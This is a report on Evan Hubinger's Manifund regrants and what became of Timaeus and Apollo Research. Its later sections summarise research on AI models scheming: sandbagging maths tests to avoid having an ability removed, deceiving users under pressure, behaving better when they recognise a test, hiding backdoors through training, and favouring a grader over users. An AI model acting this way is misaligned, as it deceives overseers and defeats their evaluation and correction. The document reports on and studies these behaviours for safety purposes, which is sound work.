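# Evan Hubinger's AI safety grants through Manifund, 2023–2024, and what became of them

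## How Manifund's regranting worked and what Hubinger funded

Manifund is a US charity that hosts public funding proposals on its website and passes donations to them. In 2023 it began giving selected people, whom it calls regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. It calls the grants they make from these budgets regrants. Most of the money that year went to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

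Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the most active regrantors. In 2023 and 2024 he helped fund the group that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He also supported ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, and independent research by Lawrence Chan. Two lesser-known grants went to a researcher training programme and a doctoral student.

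Manifund's directory of regrantors described Hubinger as a safety research scientist at Anthropic and a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. He was also a mentor in MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, and through it he already knew some of the people he later funded. He now leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*.

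### From donor to grantee

The model came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which distributed about $100 million in six months before the exchange collapsed in 2022. An anonymous donor who had liked the Future Fund's scheme met Manifund in May 2023 and put up about $1.5 million for a similar one. Manifund opened with 14 regrantors and roughly $2 million. Its launch announcement and published rules describe a short procedure:

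1. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors. Budgets in the first round ran from $50,000 to $400,000.
2. A person or organisation in need of money posts a public proposal, with its goals, its budget, the team's record and the ways in which the project could do harm. A regrantor can also make the first approach. Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between the two.
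3. The regrantor commits some of the budget and publishes the reasons. Other regrantors and members of the public can add to the same project.
4. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with its charitable mission. It can veto a grant for any reason but, under the rules, Manifund defers strongly to the regrantor's judgement.
5. The grantee signs an agreement, receives the money in a Manifund account and withdraws it.

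Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. The regrantors were volunteers. Nearly everything about a grant was public, including the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount, and the regrantor's explanation. Manifund advised anyone with a sensitive project to apply to other funders.

The explanation has four fields: the main points in favour of the grant, the donor's main reservations, the process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. Hubinger's answers were brief but fairly candid. On Apollo Research's project page, he named two ways the organisation could go wrong, said he and his Anthropic colleague Tristan Hume had settled on $100,000 together, and disclosed that he had mentored one of the founders. For Chan's grant, he reported no conflict of interest and said he wasn't funding the full amount because his budget was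 running out.

This makes his grants unusually easy to examine, because readers can see what worried him before anyone knew how a project would turn out. However, regrantors do not have to give a probability of success or say what would count as failure, so readers can check whether a worry came true but not how seriously he took it at the time.

### One judge or several

The case for regranting in 2023 rested mostly on speed and local knowledge. The collapse of FTX had disrupted funding, and applicants were waiting a long time for decisions. In its launch announcement, Manifund argued that one person with a budget needs less overhead than a committee, so good projects could start weeks or months earlier. Regrantors would also use their own networks to find people whom established funders had missed. Donors who cared about AI safety but could not evaluate research groups themselves could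 choose a regrantor to decide for them.

Ozzie Gooen, a former grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, welcomed the programme in the comments but thought he did his best grantmaking in a team. Managers at that fund score each proposal, and the fund supports those with a high enough average. He suggested regrantors might eventually lead small teams, with a shared back office to gather information on applicants. He also warned regrantors might not manage to spend much of their budgets.

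Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen replied that teamwork also has drawbacks, and that he would rather move fast on grants below about $20,000. He thought voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. Hubinger's two largest known grants were $100,000 each. He agreed on one of them with Hume, so regrantors did not always decide alone.

Another commenter objected to how Manifund had chosen its regrantors. One $50,000 budget had gone to the founder's partner, who built the website and had no known record as a grantmaker. Chen answered that the two of them held budgets mainly to test their own product. The complaint did not apply to Hubinger, whose expertise nobody disputed, but it points to a weakness of regranting. The quality of the grants depends on who is chosen to make them, whereas averaging votes would dilute the effect of a bad choice.

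Gooen's warning about unspent money was half right. In its review of 2023, Manifund reported that regrantors with large budgets tended to make fewer grants than those with small budgets, and to discuss them less. They were busy, and $400,000 was not enough to justify much of their time. A large part of their pool looked likely to go unspent until the last weeks of the year, when Hubinger, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave recommended enough grants to use up what they had left. The recommendations exceeded the available money, and Manifund had to reject two that it would otherwise have approved. It doubted that the best opportunities had all happened to appear in December.

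### The size of Hubinger's budget

Hubinger was one of five regrantors with large budgets. Manifund put the maximum at about $400,000 each, but their shared pool was $1.4 million, an average of $280,000 each. In its review, Manifund gave no separate figure for Hubinger but called him "very prolific and dedicated". He had made nine grants to technical AI safety projects, about half of all the grants it counted for the five. Manifund raised his budget to encourage him to continue, but did not give the amount.

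It is unclear whether Hubinger received new money for 2024. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* dates the ChinaTalk grants by him and another regrantor, Joel Becker, to 2023 and 2024, but any 2024 grant from him could have come from money left in an existing budget.

Hubinger explained his priorities grant by grant, most clearly in his case for Apollo, where he said he was excited about tests for deception, interpretability, and especially combining the two. He was "somewhat skeptical" of alignment researchers working entirely on their own, but made an exception for Chan because of Chan's record.

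Much of what he funded involves mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A network keeps track of features, which are properties of its input, such as whether a text is in French. One obstacle to this research is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated features, so researchers have to separate them instead of reading one feature from each neuron.

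### The grants and his share of each

Manifund's later summaries mostly give totals that combine Hubinger's grants with other funders' money, which makes his contribution look larger than it was. The table separates the two as far as the project pages and transaction records allow.

| Project | Date | Hubinger's share | Co-funders | Project total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental interpretability (later Timaeus) | August 2023 | $100,000 | Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch | About $143,000 |
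| Apollo Research | August–December 2023 (all regrantors) | $100,000 | Tristan Hume ($200,000), Marcus Abramovitch | $335,000–$339,000 |
| Rubi Hudson, incentives for AI predictors | September 2023 | Probably $33,000 | Three small donations, $200 in all | $33,200 |
| MATS | 2023 | Not established; under about $40,000 | Tristan Hume ($150,000), six other donors | About $190,000 |
| Lawrence Chan, independent research | Around the turn of 2023–24 | Not established; under $30,000 | Marcus Abramovitch | About $30,000 |
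| ChinaTalk | September 2023–August 2024 (both regrantors) | Not established; at most about $23,000 | Joel Becker (at least $15,000) | $37,000–$38,000 |

Only the first two shares are certain. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the dates and joint totals for Timaeus, Apollo and ChinaTalk, and the ranges reflect small differences between Manifund's own counts. The maximum for Hubinger's share of the ChinaTalk grant is the joint total minus the $10,000 and $5,000 that Becker offered on its project page. On Chan's page, Hubinger asked other funders to add to his contribution, and Abramovitch, who runs a crypto fund, supplied the rest.

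Hudson's transaction history shows one donation of $33,000 from an unnamed donor. Hudson, an economics doctoral student at the University of Toronto, has thanked Hubinger for funding the project, so Hubinger very probably gave the whole sum. The money paid for four months of work on a puzzle about predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose a person asks an AI system to predict the results of several actions, then picks the action with the best forecast. Training the system only for accuracy rewards it for steering that person towards the action whose results are easiest to predict.

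Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each against the other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Steering the choice towards a case that is easy to predict helps both equally, so it raises neither's score. Hudson proved that this scoring leads to honest prediction and that only a zero-sum arrangement produces the desired incentive. In experiments on a toy model, the method avoided manipulation in a setting that rewarded it. It also trained a model out of manipulation faster and more fully than the alternative Hudson tried. Training two predictors need not take twice as much compute, because one model can play both roles with different parts switched off.

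The project took eleven months. Hudson had counted on part-time volunteers to run the experiments, but got no usable work from them and had to learn to run them alone. The project did not achieve one of its goals, extending the method to predictors that hold different private information. The $33,000 was still well spent, because the project completed nearly everything in the plan and produced a paper ready for submission to a machine learning conference.

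The MATS grant differed from the others in that it went to a programme that already had large institutional funders and where Hubinger was a mentor. Hume gave $150,000 of the roughly $190,000 MATS had raised through Manifund by the end of 2023, so Hubinger and six other donors together gave at most $40,000. Kidd, who co-directs the programme, reported on MATS's project page that the donations had paid for 8.5 additional scholars in the winter of 2023–24, at $22,400 each. Hubinger's share therefore paid for fewer than two of them. Manifund later wrote that it found this grant less exciting than his grants to people he had mentored, who had less money and were less visible to other funders.

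The table is missing at least three of Hubinger's grants, and more likely four or more. Manifund counted nine technical grants by him in 2023, but the table lists six projects, one of which (ChinaTalk) is not technical. A Manifund project called "Agency and (Dis)Empowerment" may be one of the missing grants, but his support for it is unconfirmed. The six known grants total about $325,000 at the table's upper limits, so the missing ones could have been fairly small, or his budget could have increased by a fairly large amount.

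Hubinger does not appear to have continued regranting. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants for the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026, and none is his. He is on Manifund's published list of people it hopes to recruit as regrantors.

Hubinger's share of a project's funding doesn't measure his grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. That effect can be much smaller or larger than the amount suggests. If another funder would have paid a month later, the grant only got the project its money a month sooner. But a grant can also attract more money. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, and Kidd both added to the Timaeus project because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. He was therefore partly responsible for some of the $43,000 that others gave to the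 project, though it didn't come from his budget.

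## The 2023 grant for developmental interpretability and the growth of Timaeus

Timaeus began as a proposal for six months of research. In July 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden asked for money on Manifund to find out whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had originated the approach. The team had no funding yet, though it had applied to Lightspeed Grants and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme funded largely by Jaan Tallinn. The team's main joint achievement was a summit that had drawn about 140 people online and 40 in person.

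The team wanted to study how a network's structure forms during training, whereas most researchers in mechanistic interpretability study networks after training. They named their approach developmental interpretability after developmental biology, which explains an animal by how it grows from an embryo. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that much of a network's structure appears in phase transitions, which are sudden shifts from one way of computing to another. If so, researchers could understand a network one transition at a time. In the best case, a developer could stop training when a dangerous trait such as deceptiveness began to form.

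The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that they had undersold the idea. He argued that sudden changes in a model matter most for safety, because people watching a gradual change can extrapolate and have plenty of warning.

The team planned to start with a tiny network built to show superposition, then study induction heads, components of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. After that, it would look for transitions in various other models, identify which weights had changed at each one, and compare the results with the structures in the finished networks. It also promised a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities.

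The team expected to confirm within six months that the approach was viable, but the test was rather loose because it set no figure for how much structure had to form in transitions. Hoogland and colleagues gave a better standard in their agenda, which listed four ways they could be wrong. Transitions might account for too little of a network's structure, or happen so often that nobody could sort through them. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures they produced might not add up to an explanation of the whole network.

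### Funding someone he had mentored

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in MATS, and Manifund later described this as the ideal situation for regranting. Donors could tell from public information that Hubinger was a capable researcher, but not what he had learned about Hoogland by working with him. The argument is fairly strong here because the team had only preliminary results and few grantmakers could judge the mathematics, which made knowledge of the applicant more useful than usual.

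A mentor might overrate a former student's ideas, while equally good applicants whom no regrantor knows get nothing. Support from several regrantors would normally reduce that risk, but it counts for a bit less here because Kidd and Weinberg were partly following Hubinger. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Weinberg was also excited about the proposal herself and offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, which Hubinger accepted. Hoogland had also applied through Manifund's open call, so Hubinger could have found the project without knowing him.

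According to that newsletter, Hubinger also initiated a $60,000 grant for the project on agency and disempowerment, and matched Marcus Abramovitch's contribution to a $30,000 project on steering models through their internal activations. The newsletter also reports that his budget increased by $50,000 that summer.

Timaeus announced at its launch in October 2023 that Hubinger was an adviser. The role gave the team continued access to his advice, but it also made him a less independent judge of the grant's results.

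### Measuring a network's complexity

The team's main tool came from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. This mathematical theory covers learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, but that count is misleading when many parameters can change without affecting the output.

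The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and shifts that belief as data arrive. The share of belief that goes to a region of settings depends on the region's free energy, F, and a lower free energy means a larger share:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss (the model's error) in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures complexity. When λ is measured around one trained model, it is called the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It depends on how quickly the set of nearly-as-good settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss gets smaller. The LLC is lower for a model in a broad, flat valley of the loss than for one in a narrow pit.

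A small example shows how this works. Take two models with two parameters each, w₁ and w₂, both able to reach a loss of zero:

- In the first model the loss is w₁² + w₂², which has the shape of a round bowl. The settings with a loss below some small number ε fill a disc. Its area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.
- In the second model the loss is w₁² alone, which has the shape of a trough, because w₂ has no effect. The settings with a loss below ε fill a strip. Its width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2.

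The two models have the same number of parameters, but the trough is half as complex. At n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2, so the free energies differ by half that, or about 4.6. Belief is proportional to e^(−F), so the odds are roughly 100 to 1 in favour of the trough.

The bowl can still be more probable than the trough if it fits the data better. Suppose the bowl's lowest loss is 0.001 lower than the trough's. With 1,000 examples, the bowl's better fit lowers its free energy by 1, but its extra complexity raises it by about 3.5, so the trough is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 10 and the extra complexity raises it by 4.6, so the bowl is more probable. The switch, which the theory calls a phase transition, comes at about 4,200 examples. It is fairly abrupt because the odds change exponentially with the difference in free energy.

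Calculating λ exactly is impractical for a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the learning coefficient*, estimated it by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss near w* − loss at w*), where β = 1/log n

The researchers start from w*, the parameters that training produced, and let them wander at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards w*. They average the loss along the way. If small changes soon damage the model's performance, the average rises well above the starting loss and the estimate is high. In the example with equal lowest losses, nβ is about 1,086 at n = 10,000. The average loss is about 0.00092 in the bowl and 0.00046 in the trough, and multiplying by 1,086 again gives 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the trough.

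The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whose transitions occur as it sees more data, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set of parameters step by step, and its transitions occur as the number of steps grows. Hoogland and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that most sudden changes in training are transitions in the theory's sense, because the same loss landscape shapes both kinds of learning.

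Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed their agenda, considered it one of the most interesting in the field but thought this link was missing. The theory also lacked an account of what makes neural network architectures special. She would have put less weight on phase transitions and more on generalisation, how a model behaves on data it was not trained on.

### What the experiments found

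Zhongtian Chen and colleagues tested the conjecture on the tiny network from the proposal in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow on a page. The team derived an exact formula for the loss and found that arrangements in which the arrowheads form a regular polygon are critical points, where the loss is locally flat.

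The Bayesian learner moved between these polygons as the number of examples grew, in line with the free energy formula. Ordinary training also moved between them, from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, often in sudden steps. This is good evidence that the two kinds of transition are related, but it comes from a network with 18 parameters.

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained a language model with about three million parameters and another small transformer that had to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC throughout training, divided training into stages at the points where it levelled off, and checked whether the models' behaviour and internal components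 changed between stages.

They found that both did. The language model first learned which words commonly follow each other, then learned longer common phrases, and then formed induction heads. In some stages the loss changed only slightly while the LLC fell substantially, so a researcher tracking only the loss would have missed a change in how the model computed its answers.

In its 2024 funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus said it had shown that the approach was viable. It reported that it had confirmed phase transitions in simple models and found hidden stages of development in more realistic ones. It acknowledged that the larger models do not go through the sharp transitions seen in the small ones, but argued that the same theory applies to their stages.

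That is a significant retreat from the original proposal, in which the team said it had reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process". The experiments support the weaker claim that training has stages, some of which the LLC can reveal when the loss does not. They do not show whether most of the important structure in a large network forms in transitions, which was the first of the agenda's four worries. Wentworth's safety argument is also weaker if large models change more gradually.

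In Manifund's later review of the grant, Jesse Richardson wrote that the key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated. That is too generous, though he did say he was not well placed to judge the research agenda. The six months of funding were still a success in a more modest sense, because by the end the team had completed the core experiments and had a working tool.

Later studies made the LLC look more useful. Wang and colleagues calculated it for selected weights and kinds of data, and Timaeus reported that the results tracked how the parts of a three-million-parameter model took on different roles. Some of the model's induction heads turned out to be partly specialised in computer code. In a model trained on regression problems, Liam Carroll and colleagues found a trade-off between a simple solution with higher error and a more complex one with lower error, like the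 trade-off between the trough and the bowl.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote on the 2024 request's page that the team impressed him, but that he did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach would work. He had seen other elegant theories of neural networks, such as the neural tangent kernel, explain little in practice, so he wanted more evidence than usual. He expected Timaeus to notice and change direction if the theory was a dead end. Gleave disclosed that he advised the group informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's office space.

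He also gave Timaeus some credit for making the study of networks during training more popular. EleutherAI, another research group, had started similar work. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of a survey of AI safety research, puts the field at 10 to 50 full-time staff.

### The 2024 request and its results

In 2024, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for eight months of work applying the local learning coefficient (LLC) to safety problems. It received $80,680, or 12%. There is no sign that Hubinger contributed. Hoogland thanked Gleave, Austin Chen and "all donors" when he closed the project in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work stopped.

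The team had planned four projects and completed none of them in the form it had proposed:

- **Tests based on a model's internal workings.** The team wanted to use the LLC to distinguish a model that had memorised a benchmark from one that had learned to solve it. It never published this work, partly because other researchers had taken up some of the main ideas independently.
- **Detecting backdoors**, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Timaeus did not build a detector, but other researchers succeeded with a closely related method.
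- **Simplicity and deception.** This project started from a paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who had found that training a language model against its backdoor could hide the behaviour instead of removing it. Timaeus turned the conceptual part into a position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, and continued the applied part in later research.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking**, in which a user overcomes a model's safety training with a very long series of examples. The team did not do this project, though it studied related questions elsewhere.

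This is a weak record against the plan, but the team could hardly have carried out all of it with an eighth of the money. Grants from other funders kept the organisation going, and the work fed into two later papers. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute funded, compares LLC estimates with how far researchers can compress language models before performance suffers. The two measures are closely related, which supports the claim that the LLC measures something real about complexity in models far larger than those studied in 2023. *Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse of the interpretability problem, which is how to choose training data that would give a model a desired internal structure. Timaeus is applying this approach to biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

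### The merger and the 53-fold return

Timaeus's funding grew much faster than the evidence for its original hypothesis. SFF gave it $455,000 in late 2023. In 2025 it received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until that November. In June 2026 Timaeus announced a merger into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever.

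Manifund (2026) calculated what its regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023, which gave a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had ever budgeted for regranting. Manifund has since repeated the figure in its appeal for donations to the 2026 programme.

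The figure is doubtful because, according to Resolution, only $108 million of the grant is a base amount. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Twenty per cent of the base is $21.6 million, which gives a 36-fold return. The regrantors' stake would then be worth slightly less than the $5.2 million.

Manifund also left out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes as a company sells new shares. If funders had taken a fifth of the imaginary company every year, the 2023 funders would have kept about half of their original stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the 36-fold return would fall to about 18-fold. On the other hand, the 20% credited to Timaeus is a guess and could be too low, given how many of Resolution's founders came from there.

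More fundamentally, later funding is a weak measure of what research is worth. Investors buy startup shares to make a profit, so the price reflects what they think the company will earn. A grant pays for the work, so its size depends on salaries and computing bills as well as on quality. A group that reached equally good results more cheaply would score worse on Manifund's measure.

The $160 million also reflects the judgement of a single funder, which confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution argued for the money largely on the prospect of using AI to automate alignment research. That may be a good bet, but it differs from Hubinger's 2023 bet on phase transitions.

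### How much time the grant saved

The better argument for the grant is speed. Hoogland told Manifund that it was the team's first research funding and that they "could start months earlier" because of it. Manifund connects this with *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Manifund argues that if the companies are that close, starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable.

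That only follows if the project is still three months further along when the critical period arrives. A head start can easily disappear over several years, as hiring or computing power becomes the main constraint. Resolution's plans also depend on AI systems that have only recently become able to make real progress on theory, so the time saved in 2023 may not have sped up that part of its work much.

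The team would probably have found money without Manifund. It had already applied to SFF, and the SFF grant arrived only a few months after the regrants. Richardson also thought the later funding would probably have come anyway, though he did not consider it guaranteed. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in securing it, and Manifund believes that Hubinger's and Kidd's public comments likely helped. Hoogland, as a grantee, and Manifund, as a fundraiser, both have reasons to overstate this effect, but the claim is plausible because other funders would have had trouble judging such an unfamiliar area of mathematics. The regrants most likely gave the team a head start of around three months and a somewhat better chance of getting the SFF grant.

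## The 2023 grant to Apollo Research and its move from interpretability to evaluations

Apollo Research already had about $2 million when Hubinger supported it. Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and six colleagues launched the organisation in London in May 2023 to detect deception in AI models. Open Philanthropy made the largest contribution, $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). SFF added about $500,000, and smaller donors gave less than $200,000 between them.

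Apollo had enough funding to pay its existing team for about a year. In its Manifund proposal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it asked for about $600,000 more. One of the new researchers would work on interpretability, one on behavioural evaluations (tests of what a model does) and one on both.

When Apollo Research launched, it planned to work on both interpretability and behavioural tests. It expected a sufficiently capable deceptive model to pass any test of its behaviour, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside the model. Interpretability wasn't yet good enough for the most advanced models, so one team would improve it while another built the tests. Apollo planned to combine the two later.

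### Why three regrantors paid

Hubinger wrote that his ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would be close to Apollo's. He had mentored Hobbhahn in MATS and was confident that Hobbhahn could make a real attempt at the agenda. He felt similarly about Sharkey, whom he had met.

He worried that Apollo would hire too quickly. He also thought a small organisation might struggle to get access to the most advanced models, in which case its researchers might do more good at a company that had them.

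Hume, who gave twice as much, relied more on published work. He wrote that research by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to interpretability at Anthropic. He also thought that outsiders could make progress on Apollo's problems without much computing power, and that a London office could hire people who would have trouble getting American visas.

Abramovitch praised the team and bet that a review two years later would find Apollo had done better per dollar than most grants. However, he found Apollo expensive per person and couldn't see why Open Philanthropy and SFF didn't fund it fully. He preferred that it become a nonprofit rather than a company selling audits.

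Hubinger declared the mentoring as a conflict of interest, but not his job at Anthropic, where Hume also worked. Apollo hoped to test models from Anthropic and similar companies. The conflict was mild because the money came from Manifund's donor rather than Anthropic. It was still worth disclosing, because an evaluator might hesitate to criticise a company whose staff had helped to fund it.

### Interpretability: from features to parameters

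Apollo's early interpretability work used sparse dictionary learning to deal with superposition. In this method, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activity in one layer as a combination of a few entries from a long list, hoping that each entry corresponds to one feature. Researchers usually train the second network to reproduce the layer's activity, but Apollo trained it to preserve the original network's final output, so that the entries would capture what the original network uses.

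Another project went badly. Apollo Research (2024) reported in its one-year review that it had tried to develop a new interpretability framework and a matching technique from scratch in about nine months. It moved to large models before it was sure of the results on small ones, and the findings were mostly negative. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months in case it sped up AI capabilities, and the lack of outside feedback did more harm than it had expected.

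Apollo then tried a more ambitious method called parameter decomposition, which it described in its *18-month update* (2024). A dictionary can list a network's features without explaining how the network's parameters compute them, so this method splits the parameters themselves into parts. The parts must add up to the original network. Each should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

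For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. A researcher could split it into a part that handles x and a part that handles y, but most inputs would need both. Another way to split it is:

- Part A adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs.
- Part B adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts the same amount from the second.

These parts also add up to the original layer. Only part A contributes when x = y, and only part B contributes when x = −y. If the data contain only those two kinds of input, each input needs just one part, so the method favours this split. The researcher learns that the layer has one mechanism for what x and y have in common and another for how they differ.

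Apollo tried the method on toy networks designed to test it and found encouraging results, though problems remained. Sharkey announced the first version in January 2025.

The team also tried combining interpretability with deception testing, the part of the agenda that had most attracted Hubinger. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was deceiving someone. The preliminary results suggested that probes could be one safeguard among several but weren't reliable enough to use alone.

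In December 2024 Apollo still wanted to expand its interpretability team and become a major centre for such research outside the AI companies. By autumn 2025 it had stopped recruiting for the team, writing in a job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), "We are not hiring for interpretability roles." Sharkey and his colleague Lucius Bushnaq are now at the interpretability company Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Sharkey's team has since produced two further versions of parameter decomposition.

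Apollo does not appear to have published a date or a reason for the change. Sharkey's departure is one likely cause, though it could also have been a result. Funding is another likely cause, since Apollo was still looking for a large funder for interpretability at the end of 2024, while governments and AI companies were already paying it for evaluations. The interpretability research continued after the change, so this half of the grant wasn't wasted, but Goodfire now deserves much of the credit for it.

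### Testing models for scheming

Apollo Research's evaluations test for scheming, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. A typical test puts a model in a simulated workplace with a task, some tools and a reason to be dishonest. Researchers check whether the model lies, sabotages something or deliberately underperforms, and read its written reasoning for signs of intent. In one experiment, models failed maths questions on purpose because scoring well would have led to their mathematical ability being removed.

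Apollo's first prominent result came in November 2023, when it showed officials at the UK AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its users. A year later it tested OpenAI's o1 before release and found that several leading models could scheme in similar settings. Apollo concluded that developers could no longer cite an inability to scheme as evidence that such models were safe. The tests showed much less about how often models would scheme in ordinary use, because the scenarios gave them a motive.

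Developers use the results in release decisions and publish them in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 among the models whose cards include Apollo's tests. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026, and compared it with its pre-release versions and other recent models. The largest companies now regularly use Apollo's evaluations to check new models, which was only a hope in 2023.

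### Training against scheming

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could reduce scheming. They taught o3 written rules against lying, deliberate underperformance and other covert misbehaviour, and trained it to reason about the rules before acting. The rate of scheming in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

However, models may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation does affect how models behave. In an invented example, a model that schemes in 4% of real cases, but never when it recognises a test, would also score 0.4% if it recognised nine tests out of ten. The low rate is therefore good evidence about behaviour in tests and weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access to models, including their internal workings. The need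 to examine those workings was the original case for having an interpretability team.

A further study with OpenAI looked at where such behaviour might come from. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what users want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

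In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, to see which it would follow. The later versions sided with the grader more often, which suggests that more reinforcement learning can push a model toward doing so. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't establish how strong the tendency is in released models.

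Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations had become its second priority, after research on whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. It reasoned that tests of current models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Since Hubinger's grant, Apollo has first dropped interpretability and then put research on the causes of scheming ahead of evaluations.

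### Access to models

Hubinger's worry about access was reasonable but proved too pessimistic. Within 18 months Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The debate has since moved from whether outsiders can test a model to how much of its development they can examine.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

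In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that OpenAI had agreed to a trial in which six Apollo staff would work inside the company for four months. They would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them.

Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation and said that discussions were continuing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already welcomed the trial but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*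 (2026) reports that OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report, though Apollo can publicly describe any limits it encounters. Access still depends on the company being examined, so Hubinger's concern still applies, though less strongly.

### Growth and a new legal form

On its project page, Apollo responded to the worry about hiring by saying that it had enough ideas but too few people to run experiments, that its managers were experienced, and that it could pause after any round of hiring. It expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it found the money.

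Apollo had 15 staff by that May, up from seven about eight months earlier, and stayed within 2% of its budget in the last two full quarters. By 2026 it had about 40 staff. It overextended itself in the scope of its projects rather than in its headcount. Besides the failed interpretability framework, it had to cut back an attempt to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive. Its complaint about hiring was the opposite of Hubinger's. It said a lack of money had prevented it from making quick, firm offers, and some candidates had gone to industry instead.

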